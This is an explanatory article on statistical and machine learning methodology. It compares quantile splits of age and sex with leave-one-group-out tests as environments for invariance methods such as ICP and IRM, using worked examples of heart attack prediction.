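# Demographic subgroups as test environments: quantile splits on age and gender compared with excluding one group

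## Environments, invariance and cross-sectional features

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses a person's recorded characteristics (the inputs) to forecast something not yet known (the outcome). Hospitals, banks and public agencies routinely apply such models to people who differ from those in the training data, so researchers want to test a model's robustness before anyone depends on it. Demographic groups are convenient for this because most datasets about people record age and sex or gender.

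Suppose a team has the health records of 40,000 men and women of all adult ages and wants to forecast who will have a heart attack within five years. It also wants to know whether its model will work on people unlike those it was fitted to. The team could leave one group, such as all the women, out of training and measure the model's errors on them. Or it could divide the whole sample into several groups by age and sex together and compare how the inputs relate to heart attacks in each.

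Single-attribute exclusion, which leaves out everyone with one value or range of values of a single attribute, is common. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) treats the men in a well-known income dataset as familiar data and the women as unfamiliar. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trains on patients aged 75 or under and tests on patients aged 76 or over. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses a more extreme cutoff, training only on people aged 32 or under in a stroke dataset.

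Some benchmarks use several groups. *BEDS-Bench* (2021), which tests models of health records, divides adults into five age bands, the youngest up to 50 and the oldest above 80, and separately into women and men. *WOODS* (2022) divides sleep recordings into four age groups. The most important design for what follows splits age at its quantiles, the values that divide an ordered sample into parts of equal size, and combines the resulting age groups with sex. If the age quartiles in the team's records are 41, 56 and 69, each quarter holds about 10,000 people, and dividing each quarter by sex gives eight groups, one of which is women over 69.

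### The basic terms

An environment is a part of the data with its own distribution of inputs and outcome. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives hospitals, scanners, laboratories, countries and periods as examples. Many papers call an environment a "domain". Each hospital in the team's records could serve as an environment, and so could each cell. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Testing the men's model on women is an OOD test, unlike testing it on a randomly held-out tenth of the men.

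Sex and age at entry are cross-sectional features, meaning that the records hold one value per person. Blood pressure is not cross-sectional, because a nurse measures it at every visit. Building environments from a cross-sectional feature keeps each person in one cell, whereas splitting on the latest blood pressure would move people between cells from visit to visit. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, also assume that each unit appears in only one environment.

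Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model $f$ with the smallest average error over the $n$ pooled training records,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ are one person's inputs, $y_i$ that person's outcome and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong forecast. For the team this means throwing all 40,000 records together. No term in the formula refers to cells, so a relationship that helps on average stays in the model even if it fails in one of them.

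A spurious feature is an input that predicts the outcome in some environments, but its relationship to the outcome changes in others. Suppose the records show whether a doctor ordered a blood test for heart damage. If doctors order the test readily for older men but order it for young women only when the signs are strong, an order predicts a heart attack in both groups, though much more strongly in young women. A model fitted to the men would give the order too little weight when applied to young women.

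*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of why ERM relies on such inputs. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a later measurement $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2 = 10$, and in the other $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both. A regression on both inputs gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, which is 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. With equal amounts of data pooled from the two, ERM gives 0.06 and 0.94. Almost all the weight is on $X_2$ because it is closer to $Y$ than $X_1$ is. If something disturbs $X_2$ in a new environment, such as a change of laboratory, the forecast error can grow without limit, even though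 the relationship between $X_1$ and $Y$ is unchanged.

### Invariance

The regression on $X_1$ has the property that the rest of the subject turns on. Write $X_S$ for the inputs in a set $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the collection of environments. The set $S$ is invariant if

$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}.$$

In other words, among people with the same values of the inputs in $S$, the outcome has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the inputs may differ between environments by any amount.

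A set of inputs is invariant only relative to a particular collection of environments. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of the outcome form an invariant set, provided that the differences between environments do not directly affect the outcome. Other sets can be invariant too, and if the environments are all alike, invariance rules out very little. Even the empty set of inputs, which predicts nothing, is invariant when the outcome is equally frequent in every environment. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), therefore tests every subset of inputs and keeps only the inputs common to all subsets that pass. The next section discusses how many environments such methods need and how different these must be.

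### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Under covariate shift, two groups differ in the distribution of the inputs but have the same distribution of the outcome given the inputs. Under conditional shift, also written as Y|X shift, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs differs between the groups. The invented figures below have one input, high blood pressure, and 1,000 people per column.

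| | Men | Women, if only covariate shift | Women, if only conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with high blood pressure | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Heart attacks among them | 120 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 75 (12.5%) |
| Heart attacks among the rest | 20 (5%) | 35 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Heart attacks in all | 140 (14%) | 95 (9.5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

A model fitted to the men predicts a heart attack risk of 20% for people with high blood pressure and 5% for people without it. For the women, it predicts 95 heart attacks in the middle column and 140 in the last, but 95 occur in both. Because the women's overall rate is the same in both cases, the team can tell the cases apart only by comparing men and women with the same blood pressure.

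Where does a conditional shift come from, if a heart works by the same laws in both groups? Often from something that nobody recorded. Suppose that among people with high blood pressure 30% of smokers have a heart attack and 10% of non-smokers, men and women alike, and that smoking makes no difference to the rest. If half of these men smoke, their risk is 20%. If one in eight of the women smokes, theirs is 12.5%, which is the last column of the table. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, state the general rule. With recorded causes $C$ and unrecorded causes $U$,

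$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU,$$

so the left side varies between environments whenever the mix of unrecorded causes does, even though the mechanism $P(Y \mid C, U)$ is fixed. Adding smoking to the inputs would turn this conditional shift back into a covariate shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, think missing variables of this kind explain why conditional shifts are so common in tabular data, and the later version of the same study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, again finds them the most prevalent type.

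A direct effect of the environment on the outcome is harder to correct. Slavutsky and Blei point out that if hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, then in general no choice or transformation of the inputs makes the diagnosis independent of the hospital. Age and sex may well affect heart disease directly, which is one reason to be careful about using them as environments the way hospitals are used.

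The definition is also a problem when the splitting feature is itself an input. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of conditional shift is ill-defined where the two groups' inputs do not overlap. If sex is an input, no man in the data has exactly the same inputs as any woman, so the data contain no matching cases whose risks could be compared. The comparison has to use the other inputs, and *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* does remove the splitting column after the split. However, a removed column behaves like an unrecorded cause. If age matters to the outcome and the remaining inputs do not capture it, then by the formula above, dropping age produces a conditional shift between age groups.

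Terminology varies between papers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ "concept shift", while *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls it "posterior drift". Confusingly, *TAFFY* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, the distribution of inputs within each outcome class, while the share of each class stays fixed.

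Invariance is a weaker assumption than pure covariate shift. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the share of smokers differs between hospitals but the link from smoking to lung cancer does not. Covariate shift would require the distribution of the diagnosis given all recorded inputs to be the same at every hospital, while invariance requires this only given a chosen set of inputs, here smoking.

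### Methods that train on several environments

Domain generalization aims to use data from several environments to fit a model that will work in a new environment where no outcomes are available. The formal goal is usually to minimize the model's largest error across all the environments it might encounter. Because error can't be measured in unseen environments, each method needs some principle for generalizing to them from the observed ones.

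Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a transformation $\Phi$ of the inputs on top of which one and the same final predictor $w$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. In their two-environment example a transformation that keeps $X_2$ fails the constraint, since the best coefficients differ, and one that keeps only $X_1$ passes. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice they replace the constraint with a penalty. It asks, for each environment separately, whether scaling all the forecasts up or down a little would reduce the error there, and it grows with the size of the possible gain. For the team, a model that overstates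 risk among young women and understates it among old men would pay this penalty even if its average error were excellent.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the error of whichever group fares worst, $\min_f \max_g R^g(f)$, where $R^g$ is the average error in group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, illustrate the need for it with photographs of celebrities, in which blond men are rare. A network trained by ERM to recognize hair colour was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% of the time in its worst group. A model can do well in every known group without being invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, a worst-case solution also solves a reweighted version of ordinary training, at least to first order. In their example, a model trained with any such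 reweighting still relies mostly on $X_2$.

Both methods need an environment label during training, that is, a column showing which environment each record came from. Group DRO needs the labels to find the worst group. IRM needs them to find the inputs whose relationship with the outcome is stable across environments, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data alone can be insufficient for this. In their example, two yes-or-no inputs predict a yes-or-no outcome in two equally large environments. In the first scenario, $X_1$ matches the outcome 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time in both, while $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments produces identical data in the two scenarios, with $X_1$ matching in 75%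 of records and $X_2$ in 85%, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled records alone which input is stable. With the labels, an algorithm can identify the stable input by comparing match rates across environments.

Clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata on where and how each record arose, as *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes, but they seldom lack age and sex, which explains much of the appeal of demographic cells. Fairness research offers a precedent for using such groups as environments. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that IRM with a protected attribute as the environment label directly targets a known fairness criterion, under which people with the same forecast have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

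### Three questions to keep apart

The question of whether a model will hold up can mean several things. The team may want to know whether this model will work for a named group, such as women over 69. They can find out by measuring its error in that fixed population. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish performance on a specific, fixed environment from expected performance on a new one drawn at random.

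Or the team may want to know whether the model relies on relationships that are stable across environments. Accuracy in one group doesn't show this, because a model can use an unstable input and still predict well wherever that input's relationship to the outcome holds. Using only stable inputs doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. Zuo and Wang simulate an outcome with one recorded and one unrecorded cause, plus an extra input that stands in for the unrecorded one. With every variance set to 1, the best linear forecast from the recorded cause alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding the stand-in lowers it to 1.5. Adding noise of variance 16 to the stand-in, without refitting the model, raises its error to 5.5. The two models have equal error when the added noise has variance 2. The more stable model can therefore be less accurate in a given group, and whether stability or accuracy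 there matters more depends on how large a disturbance the team expects.

Finally, before training any model, the team may ask whether the dataset suits an invariance method such as IRM. IRM requires an environment label, which the eight cells of age and sex supply. The cells help only if the spurious relationships vary between them while the relationships worth keeping stay the same. If doctors order the blood test by the same habits for everyone, for example, the cells give IRM no basis for dropping it.

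## Why excluding one group does not test invariance across environments

### What exclusion measures

Single-attribute exclusion is the right test when a model will be used on a group missing from its training data. For example, a hospital may only be able to train on records from an old study that enrolled men, though its doctors will use the model on women too. If the hospital has outcomes for even a few thousand women, it can fit the model to the men and measure the error on the women to estimate roughly how well the model will work for them. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the errors come from covariate shift, conditional shift or something else. The same test suits a clinic that wants to use a model fitted to working-age patients on people over 75.

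Interpreting the result also requires knowing the error on women of a model trained on women. If heart attacks are harder for any model to forecast in women, a model trained on men will do worse on women than on men, even if it does as well on women as a model trained on women.

Accuracy on one excluded group does not show that a model will probably work on other unfamiliar populations, such as patients at another hospital or in another decade. Teams often run the test for that purpose, though. They have the women's records and intend to train the final model on everyone, so they exclude the women only as a stand-in for any unfamiliar population.

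### One environment, then one contrast

ICP, the method of Peters and colleagues that keeps the inputs common to all invariant sets, makes the problem exact. Write $S(\mathcal{E})$ for the inputs it would keep, given unlimited data from the environments $\mathcal{E}$:

$$S(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{S \text{ invariant across } \mathcal{E}} S.$$

If the environments do not affect the outcome directly, the direct causes form one of these sets, so $S(\mathcal{E})$ contains only direct causes, though it may miss some of them.

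With only one environment, every set of inputs is invariant because there is no second distribution to compare with. This includes the empty set, so no input is common to all the invariant sets. Adding an environment may rule out some sets, which can add inputs to the intersection of those that remain but never remove any. Therefore, if $\mathcal{E}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{E}_2$, then $S(\mathcal{E}_1) \subseteq S(\mathcal{E}_2)$, where $S(\mathcal{E})$ is the intersection of all sets that are invariant across the environments in $\mathcal{E}$.

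Training on men alone supplies one environment, so $S(\mathcal{E})$ is empty however many men the data include. Training methods that use environment labels also need more than one environment. With only one, the ERM solution already meets IRM's requirement, group DRO reduces to ERM, and some benchmark code cannot train invariance methods at all. Stronger assumptions can make up for the missing environments. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) works from a single distribution by assuming an orthogonality condition, which replaces the differences between environments.

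If the team includes the women's records, it has two environments. $S(\mathcal{E})$ may now be non-empty, but the team can detect instability only in relationships that differ between men and women. A relationship that changes with age in the same way for both sexes still looks stable. A sample of men of all ages already merges many age groups, and Peters and colleagues point out that merging environments shrinks $S(\mathcal{E})$, although it gives the statistical tests more data.

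### A relationship that changes with age

A small example gives this some numbers. Let the outcome $Y$ be a continuous measure of heart disease, with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = aY + \eta,$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normal variables. $X_2$ could be a laboratory value that responds to the disease, with a slope $a$ that depends on the patient's age. From the youngest quarter to the oldest, $a$ is 2, 1, 0 and −1. Men and women have the same mix of ages, and sex has no influence on anything.

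In a quarter with slope $a$, the forecast $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ has a mean squared error of

$$(1 - b_1 - ab_2)^2 + (1 - ab_2)^2 + b_2^2.$$

Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average of this error over the training data. If $m$ and $s$ are the averages of $a$ and $a^2$ in that data, the solution is $b_2 = m/(1 + 2s - m^2)$ and $b_1 = 1 - mb_2$. Among the men, $m = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$, so the weights are 0.933 on $X_1$ and 0.133 on $X_2$, and the error is 0.933. The women have the same mix of ages, so the error on them is also 0.933. The team therefore sees no gap and concludes that its model is robust.

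The table compares this with the results when the team leaves out an age quartile. The figures assume unlimited data, so they contain no sampling error.

| Training data | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error in training data | Group left out | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.93 | Women | 0.93 |
| Three youngest quarters | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Oldest ($a=-1$) | 2.14 |
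| All but the third quarter | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | Third ($a=0$) | 1.03 |
| All but the second quarter | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 | Second ($a=1$) | 0.86 |
| Three oldest quarters | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Youngest ($a=2$) | 1.00 |

A model that uses only $X_1$, with weight 1, has an error of 1.00 in every group. It is slightly worse on average than the men's model, but on the oldest quarter it is much better than the second model in the table.

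Leaving out an age quarter does not solve the problem by itself, because only one of the four age tests clearly shows that something is wrong. When the team leaves out the second quarter, the model does better on the excluded people than on those it was trained on. When the team leaves out the youngest quarter, the remaining slopes of 1, 0 and −1 average to zero, so least squares happens to give $X_2$ no weight and the model really is stable. But the team would deploy a model trained on everyone, which has the same weights as the men's model.

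The team could have seen the problem by breaking down the women's results by age. The error of the model trained on men rises from 0.60 for the youngest quarter of women to 0.77, 1.02 and then 1.34 for the oldest, and these average to the reassuring 0.933. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) similarly evaluates IRM on a range of test environments instead of one. For its artificially coloured images, it uses 19 test environments that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation, and it reports the gap between the best and worst accuracy alongside the average.

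### The same mistake with the roles reversed

If the slope instead depends on sex, with $a = 1$ for men and $a = -1$ for women at every age, a model fitted to the men puts a weight of 0.5 on each input. Its error is 0.50 on men and 3.50 on women, so leaving out the women exposes the problem. Leaving out an age quarter does not, because the slopes of men and women cancel in the pooled data if the two groups are equally numerous. Least squares then gives $X_2$ no weight, and the error is 1.00 in both the training quarters and the one left out.

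The age test can also pass a model that uses $X_2$. The model in that last test doesn't use it, but the cancellation depends on having equal numbers of men and women. With three men to every woman, least squares gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.18. The error is then 0.71 on men and 1.50 on women, but 0.91 in every age quarter, so the age test still shows no gap.

The problem therefore comes from relying on a single contrast, rather than from using gender. The contrast that would reveal an unstable relationship depends on what makes it unstable, which the team doesn't know beforehand. Separate regressions in the eight cells of age and sex would reveal the instability in both examples. In a cell with slope $a$, the best weight on $X_2$ is $a/(1+a^2)$, so the weights are 0.4, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 across the age quarters in the first example, and 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women in the second.

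### What has to differ between environments

Splitting by age into four quarters shows that $X_2$ is unstable, but not that $X_1$ is a cause. The candidate sets of inputs are the empty set, $X_1$ alone, $X_2$ alone, and both together. In the age example, all four are invariant between men and women. Between the age quarters, the two sets that contain $X_2$ are not invariant, but the empty set still is, because $Y$ has the same distribution at every age. $S(\mathcal{E})$ therefore stays empty. Adding environments never shrinks it, but is not guaranteed to enlarge it.

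*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) explains this by splitting the usual demand for "sufficiently diverse" environments into two conditions. Descendant activation requires every set of variables that contains a descendant of the outcome (a variable the outcome influences, directly or indirectly) to fail invariance between some pair of environments. This holds if, for each descendant, some environment changes a mechanism on a path from the outcome to it. Parent activation requires the same of every set that omits a direct cause. For that, the environments must shift the distribution of each cause given the other causes, and the effects of the shift must not cancel out. If both conditions hold and no environment alters how the outcome arises from its causes, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no descendant.

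The age quarters satisfy descendant activation because $a$ changes between them, but $X_1$ has the same distribution at every age, so they do not satisfy parent activation. The split into men and women satisfies neither condition. If the variance of $X_1$ were 4 in the oldest quarter instead of 1, the variance of $Y$ there would be 5 instead of 2. The empty set would then fail the invariance test, and $S(\mathcal{E})$ would become $X_1$.

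Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, simulate each kind of failure with two environments and then correct it by adding a third. In one simulation, $X_2$ is a descendant of the outcome, and its link to the outcome is the same in the first two environments, so both $X_1$ alone and the pair $X_1, X_2$ are invariant. The link changes in the third environment, and only $X_1$ alone remains invariant. In another simulation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both cause the outcome. The mean of $X_1$ shifts from 0 to 2 between the first two environments, but the mean of $X_2$ is 0.5 in both, so a model that omits $X_2$ looks invariant. In the third environment the mean of $X_2$ is −0.5, so only the full pair remains invariant and $S(\mathcal{E})$ grows from $X_1$ to both inputs.

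These conditions can still fail through coincidence. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has similar conditions and adds that spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for a cause left out of the set. In Patel's example of cancellation, one cause pushes the outcome so close to its ceiling that shifts in the other causes no longer affect it. This could happen in the team's records among very old patients whose risk is high whatever their blood pressure.

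### How many environments are enough

The number of environments needed depends on what changes between them and on what the method is trying to find. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes if there is an undisturbed environment and, for every input, at least one environment that disturbs only that input. The number of environments this requires grows with the number of inputs. But they also prove that two environments are enough if the second disturbs the noise of every input at once, by independent random amounts. Men and women differ in many ways at once, so a contrast between them might resemble this second case, but the team can't determine from an exclusion test whether it does.

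IRM needs more variety than ICP because it searches among combinations of inputs and not just subsets. In the age example, suppose the team trains IRM on only two quarters, those with $a = 2$ and $a = 0$, and considers the forecast $0.2X_1 + 0.4X_2$. Scaling this forecast up or down would not reduce the error in either quarter, so it satisfies IRM's requirement even though it uses $X_2$. Its errors are 0.20 and 1.80, which average to 1.00, the same as the error of $X_1$ alone, so IRM's objective does not favor the stable forecast. Adding a third quarter with $a = 1$ rules out the combination, because the best scaling factor there is 1.47 instead of 1.

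ICP would not have needed the third quarter, since it compares the whole distribution of the outcome. Patel notes that IRM's condition is weaker because it concerns only the average outcome given the inputs.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a general bound for linear IRM. With $d$ inputs and a transformation that keeps $r$ dimensions, about $d - r + d/r$ training environments guarantee that invariance in training carries over to all environments, provided that they differ in sufficiently independent ways. For the two inputs and one forecast above, the bound is three. They call the bound pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Colour was the only spurious feature, so a third environment would have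 had little to rule out.

Medical records may have dozens of spurious features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show how quickly the requirement rises. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relationship with the outcome in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features have averages that vary between environments, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. The inputs are a linear mixture of both kinds.

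If the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$, then under mild conditions any linear solution that satisfies IRM's requirement and has some predictive value uses only the invariant features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, another solution satisfies the requirement, uses environmental features and has a lower training error, so minimizing IRM's objective will produce it. This solution exists because, with so few environments, some weighted sum of environmental features has the same best coefficient in all of them. That coefficient may be badly wrong in a new environment.

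Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with three invariant and six environmental features. A model could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone and 99.8% on familiar data using the environmental ones. They then reversed the relationship between the environmental features and the outcome. With six or fewer training environments, IRM mostly failed as badly as ERM, although with six it occasionally reached the stable solution. With seven or more, IRM did far better.

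By this standard, men and women together are enough to rule out one spurious feature. The eight cells of age and sex could rule out at most seven, and fewer if the cells resemble one another. The number of environments guarantees even less for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear model that agrees with the stable model on almost all the training data and nearly satisfies IRM's penalty, but behaves like a model trained with ERM in any environment far enough from the training environments.

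*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) seems to point the other way. It proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it contains and even if the mechanisms are non-linear. The method compares how the logarithm of the data's density changes from point to point in the base environment and in each auxiliary one. The mechanisms are the same in all three, so part of their contribution cancels in the difference. Dividing one auxiliary environment's difference by the other's removes the rest for any variable that causes no others. The result depends only on that variable's noise, which marks the variable as last in the causal order. The procedure then removes it and repeats.

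In simulations with 3,000 observations per environment, the algorithm's ordering error (on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty.

The conditions are demanding, however. There must be no causal loops or unrecorded common causes, the mechanisms must be invertible and identical in every environment, and the noise in every variable must shift. The age example breaks these conditions because the slope $a$, which is part of the mechanism that produces $X_2$, changes while the noise does not. The last condition also requires the outcome's own noise to shift, which changes the distribution of the outcome given its causes and so breaks the invariance that ICP needs. The team therefore couldn't rely on both results at once. Health records that omit smoking, diet and income also violate the assumption about common causes, so three demographic groups will not generally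 be enough to recover the causes of heart attacks.

### Why more age groups may not help

If the number of environments matters, the team could divide age into twenty groups instead of four. Whether this helps depends on how relationships change with age. We can add a third input to the example, another laboratory value $X_3 = (3-a)Y + \text{noise}$, again with standard normal noise. Its slopes in the four quarters are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so $X_2$ responds less to the disease as people age and $X_3$ responds more. Each is unstable, but their sum is $3Y$ plus noise at every age, and a method that searches among combinations of inputs can use it. The best forecast from $X_1$ and the sum $X_2 + X_3$ has an error of 0.18 in every age quarter, compared with 1.00 for $X_1$ alone.

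Dividing age further will not reveal the forecast's weakness as long as the two slopes always add up to 3. The same forecast has an error of 1.82 at a new hospital whose laboratory uses different tests, so that neither value depends on the disease.

The pair of slopes moves along a straight line as age increases, so the four quarters supply only one direction of change. Both theories of linear IRM exclude this case by assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues require that no environment's average be a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one, but on a straight line every point is such a combination of any two others. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related assumption, under which each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Both papers note that these conditions fail with probability zero if the environments' properties are drawn at random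 from a continuous distribution. Age groups, however, are ordered slices of one feature rather than random draws, and a steady trend with age puts them close to a line.

The rate that Wu and colleagues derive for their method supports the same conclusion. The probability that the method assigns to wrong sets of inputs falls roughly as $e^{-\kappa nE\mu}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of people per environment, $E$ is the number of environments and $\mu$ measures how clearly the environments expose the least obvious non-invariant set. The team has 40,000 people, so $nE$ is 40,000 however it divides them. Adding groups therefore makes this probability fall faster only if it raises $\mu$, and it leaves fewer people in each group from whom to estimate that group's relationships.

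Splitting on gender as well as age can add a direction of variation that age lacks. Suppose that the slope of $X_3$ is $2 - a$ among women instead of $3 - a$. The sum $X_2 + X_3$ then has a slope of 2 for women and 3 for men, and no weighted sum of the two laboratory values has the same non-zero slope in all eight cells. But the eight cells may not count as eight independent environments. If the relationships change steadily with age and the difference between the sexes is the same at every age, the eight cells lie in a single plane. Any three cells that are not on one line then determine the other five, and by the count of Rosenfeld and colleagues, all eight together rule out two spurious features rather than seven.

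## Choosing which features to split on

The number of environments matters only if the feature that separates them does not change the relationship between the outcome and its causes. The team could split its records on age, sex, body mass index, income or an earlier diagnosis, but some of these splits would make a stable relationship look unstable.

### The non-descendant rule

Peters and colleagues give a rule for splitting observational data from a single source. A team may split on a variable $U$, or on any function $h(U)$, if $U$ is not a descendant of the outcome, for example because it precedes the outcome in time. The function $h$ could assign each person to an age quartile.

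To see why, suppose that the team has recorded all the direct causes $X_{S^*}$ of the outcome, so that

$$Y = f(X_{S^*}, \varepsilon),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ stands for chance influences on $Y$ alone. Every other variable has a similar equation with its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no chain of causes loops back on itself.

1. Tracing $U$ back through its causes leads to their noise terms but never to $\varepsilon$, which enters the system only through $Y$. The same is true of the direct causes, so $\varepsilon$ is independent of $U$ and $X_{S^*}$ together.
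2. Among people whose direct causes have the values $x$, the outcome is $f(x, \varepsilon)$, and its distribution depends only on that of $\varepsilon$.
3. Knowing $U$ as well does not change the distribution of $\varepsilon$, so $P(Y \mid X_{S^*}, U) = P(Y \mid X_{S^*})$.
4. A person's age quarter holds no information beyond the person's age, so the equality also holds with $h(U)$ in place of $U$.

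The direct causes therefore remain an invariant set after the split.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) extends the rule to environments that an algorithm finds in the data. ICP keeps its guarantee against naming false causes as long as the partition does not involve descendants of the outcome. For instance, the team could run a clustering algorithm on age, sex and region of birth, or divide a long series of records into blocks of time. *A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning* (Guerrero Santillan, 2023) uses a riskier method. It fits a decision tree to the outcome for each input in turn and uses the tree's thresholds as borders between environments, without checking for descendants. Its false discovery rate was at most 0.04 on three simple simulated datasets, but a version designed for many inputs reached 0.21 on a harder one.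 The simulations do not show how much of that rate comes from splitting on descendants.

A split can satisfy the rule without being useful. Splitting people by coin flip satisfies it, but the resulting groups differ only by chance. When *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) assigned people to environments at random, IRM did not achieve good test performance.

Peters and colleagues apply the rule to 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, asking what leads to a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles, which is a two-part quantile split. Distance precedes the degree, and they assume that distance does not directly influence whether a pupil earns one. Of the 8,192 possible sets of inputs, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two inputs had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero: the pupil's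 test score and having a father without a college degree. The data also included gender and race, but Peters and colleagues did not split on them.

In the later paper *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) set a stricter rule. They require that the splitting variable be neither a descendant nor a direct cause of the outcome, and they leave it out of every set of inputs they test. Their example is national fertility rates, with continents as environments. This split is valid only if continent affects fertility entirely through the recorded inputs, such as child mortality and income per head, and they concede that this is debatable. Age at entry satisfies the original rule but probably fails the stricter one, since age may well affect heart disease in ways that no other column records.

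### Splitting on a consequence of the outcome

An invented example shows the problem with splitting on a descendant. High blood pressure raises the five-year risk of a heart attack from 5% to 20%. Regardless of blood pressure, by the end of the five years doctors have diagnosed heart failure in 60% of the people who had a heart attack and 10% of those who did not. The team splits its sample on this diagnosis.

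| | Heart attacks, everyone | Heart attacks, with the diagnosis | Heart attacks, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 125 (24%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |

Blood pressure is the only cause in this example, and it works the same way in everyone. Yet high blood pressure seems to add 36 percentage points of risk in one environment and fewer than 8 in the other, so an invariance test would reject it. The first step of the derivation above fails because the diagnosis depends on $Y$ and hence on $\varepsilon$.

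The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a heart attack with and without high blood pressure, is 4.75 in all three columns. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* that selecting people on the outcome alone distorts conditional probabilities but leaves the odds ratio unchanged. A team that compared only odds ratios would therefore not be misled here, but it could be if blood pressure also affected who received the diagnosis.

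### Judging the candidates

Age at entry passes the non-descendant rule, because a heart attack at 60 cannot change how old the patient was at 57. Age at the last visit fails the rule, because a patient who dies of a heart attack makes no further visits, so the outcome affects the age recorded.

Recorded sex also passes, because it usually dates from birth, before the outcome. A gender field can change during a person's life. A heart attack is unlikely to change it, but the direction of influence is less clear for outcomes such as depression, so the value at entry is safer.

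The causal role of **body mass index (BMI)** depends on when the nurse measured it. People often change their diet after a heart attack, so a later measurement is a descendant of the outcome. A measurement at entry precedes the heart attack, but heart disease develops over years, and undiagnosed disease may already have changed the patient's weight. The disease would then be an unrecorded common cause of BMI and the outcome.

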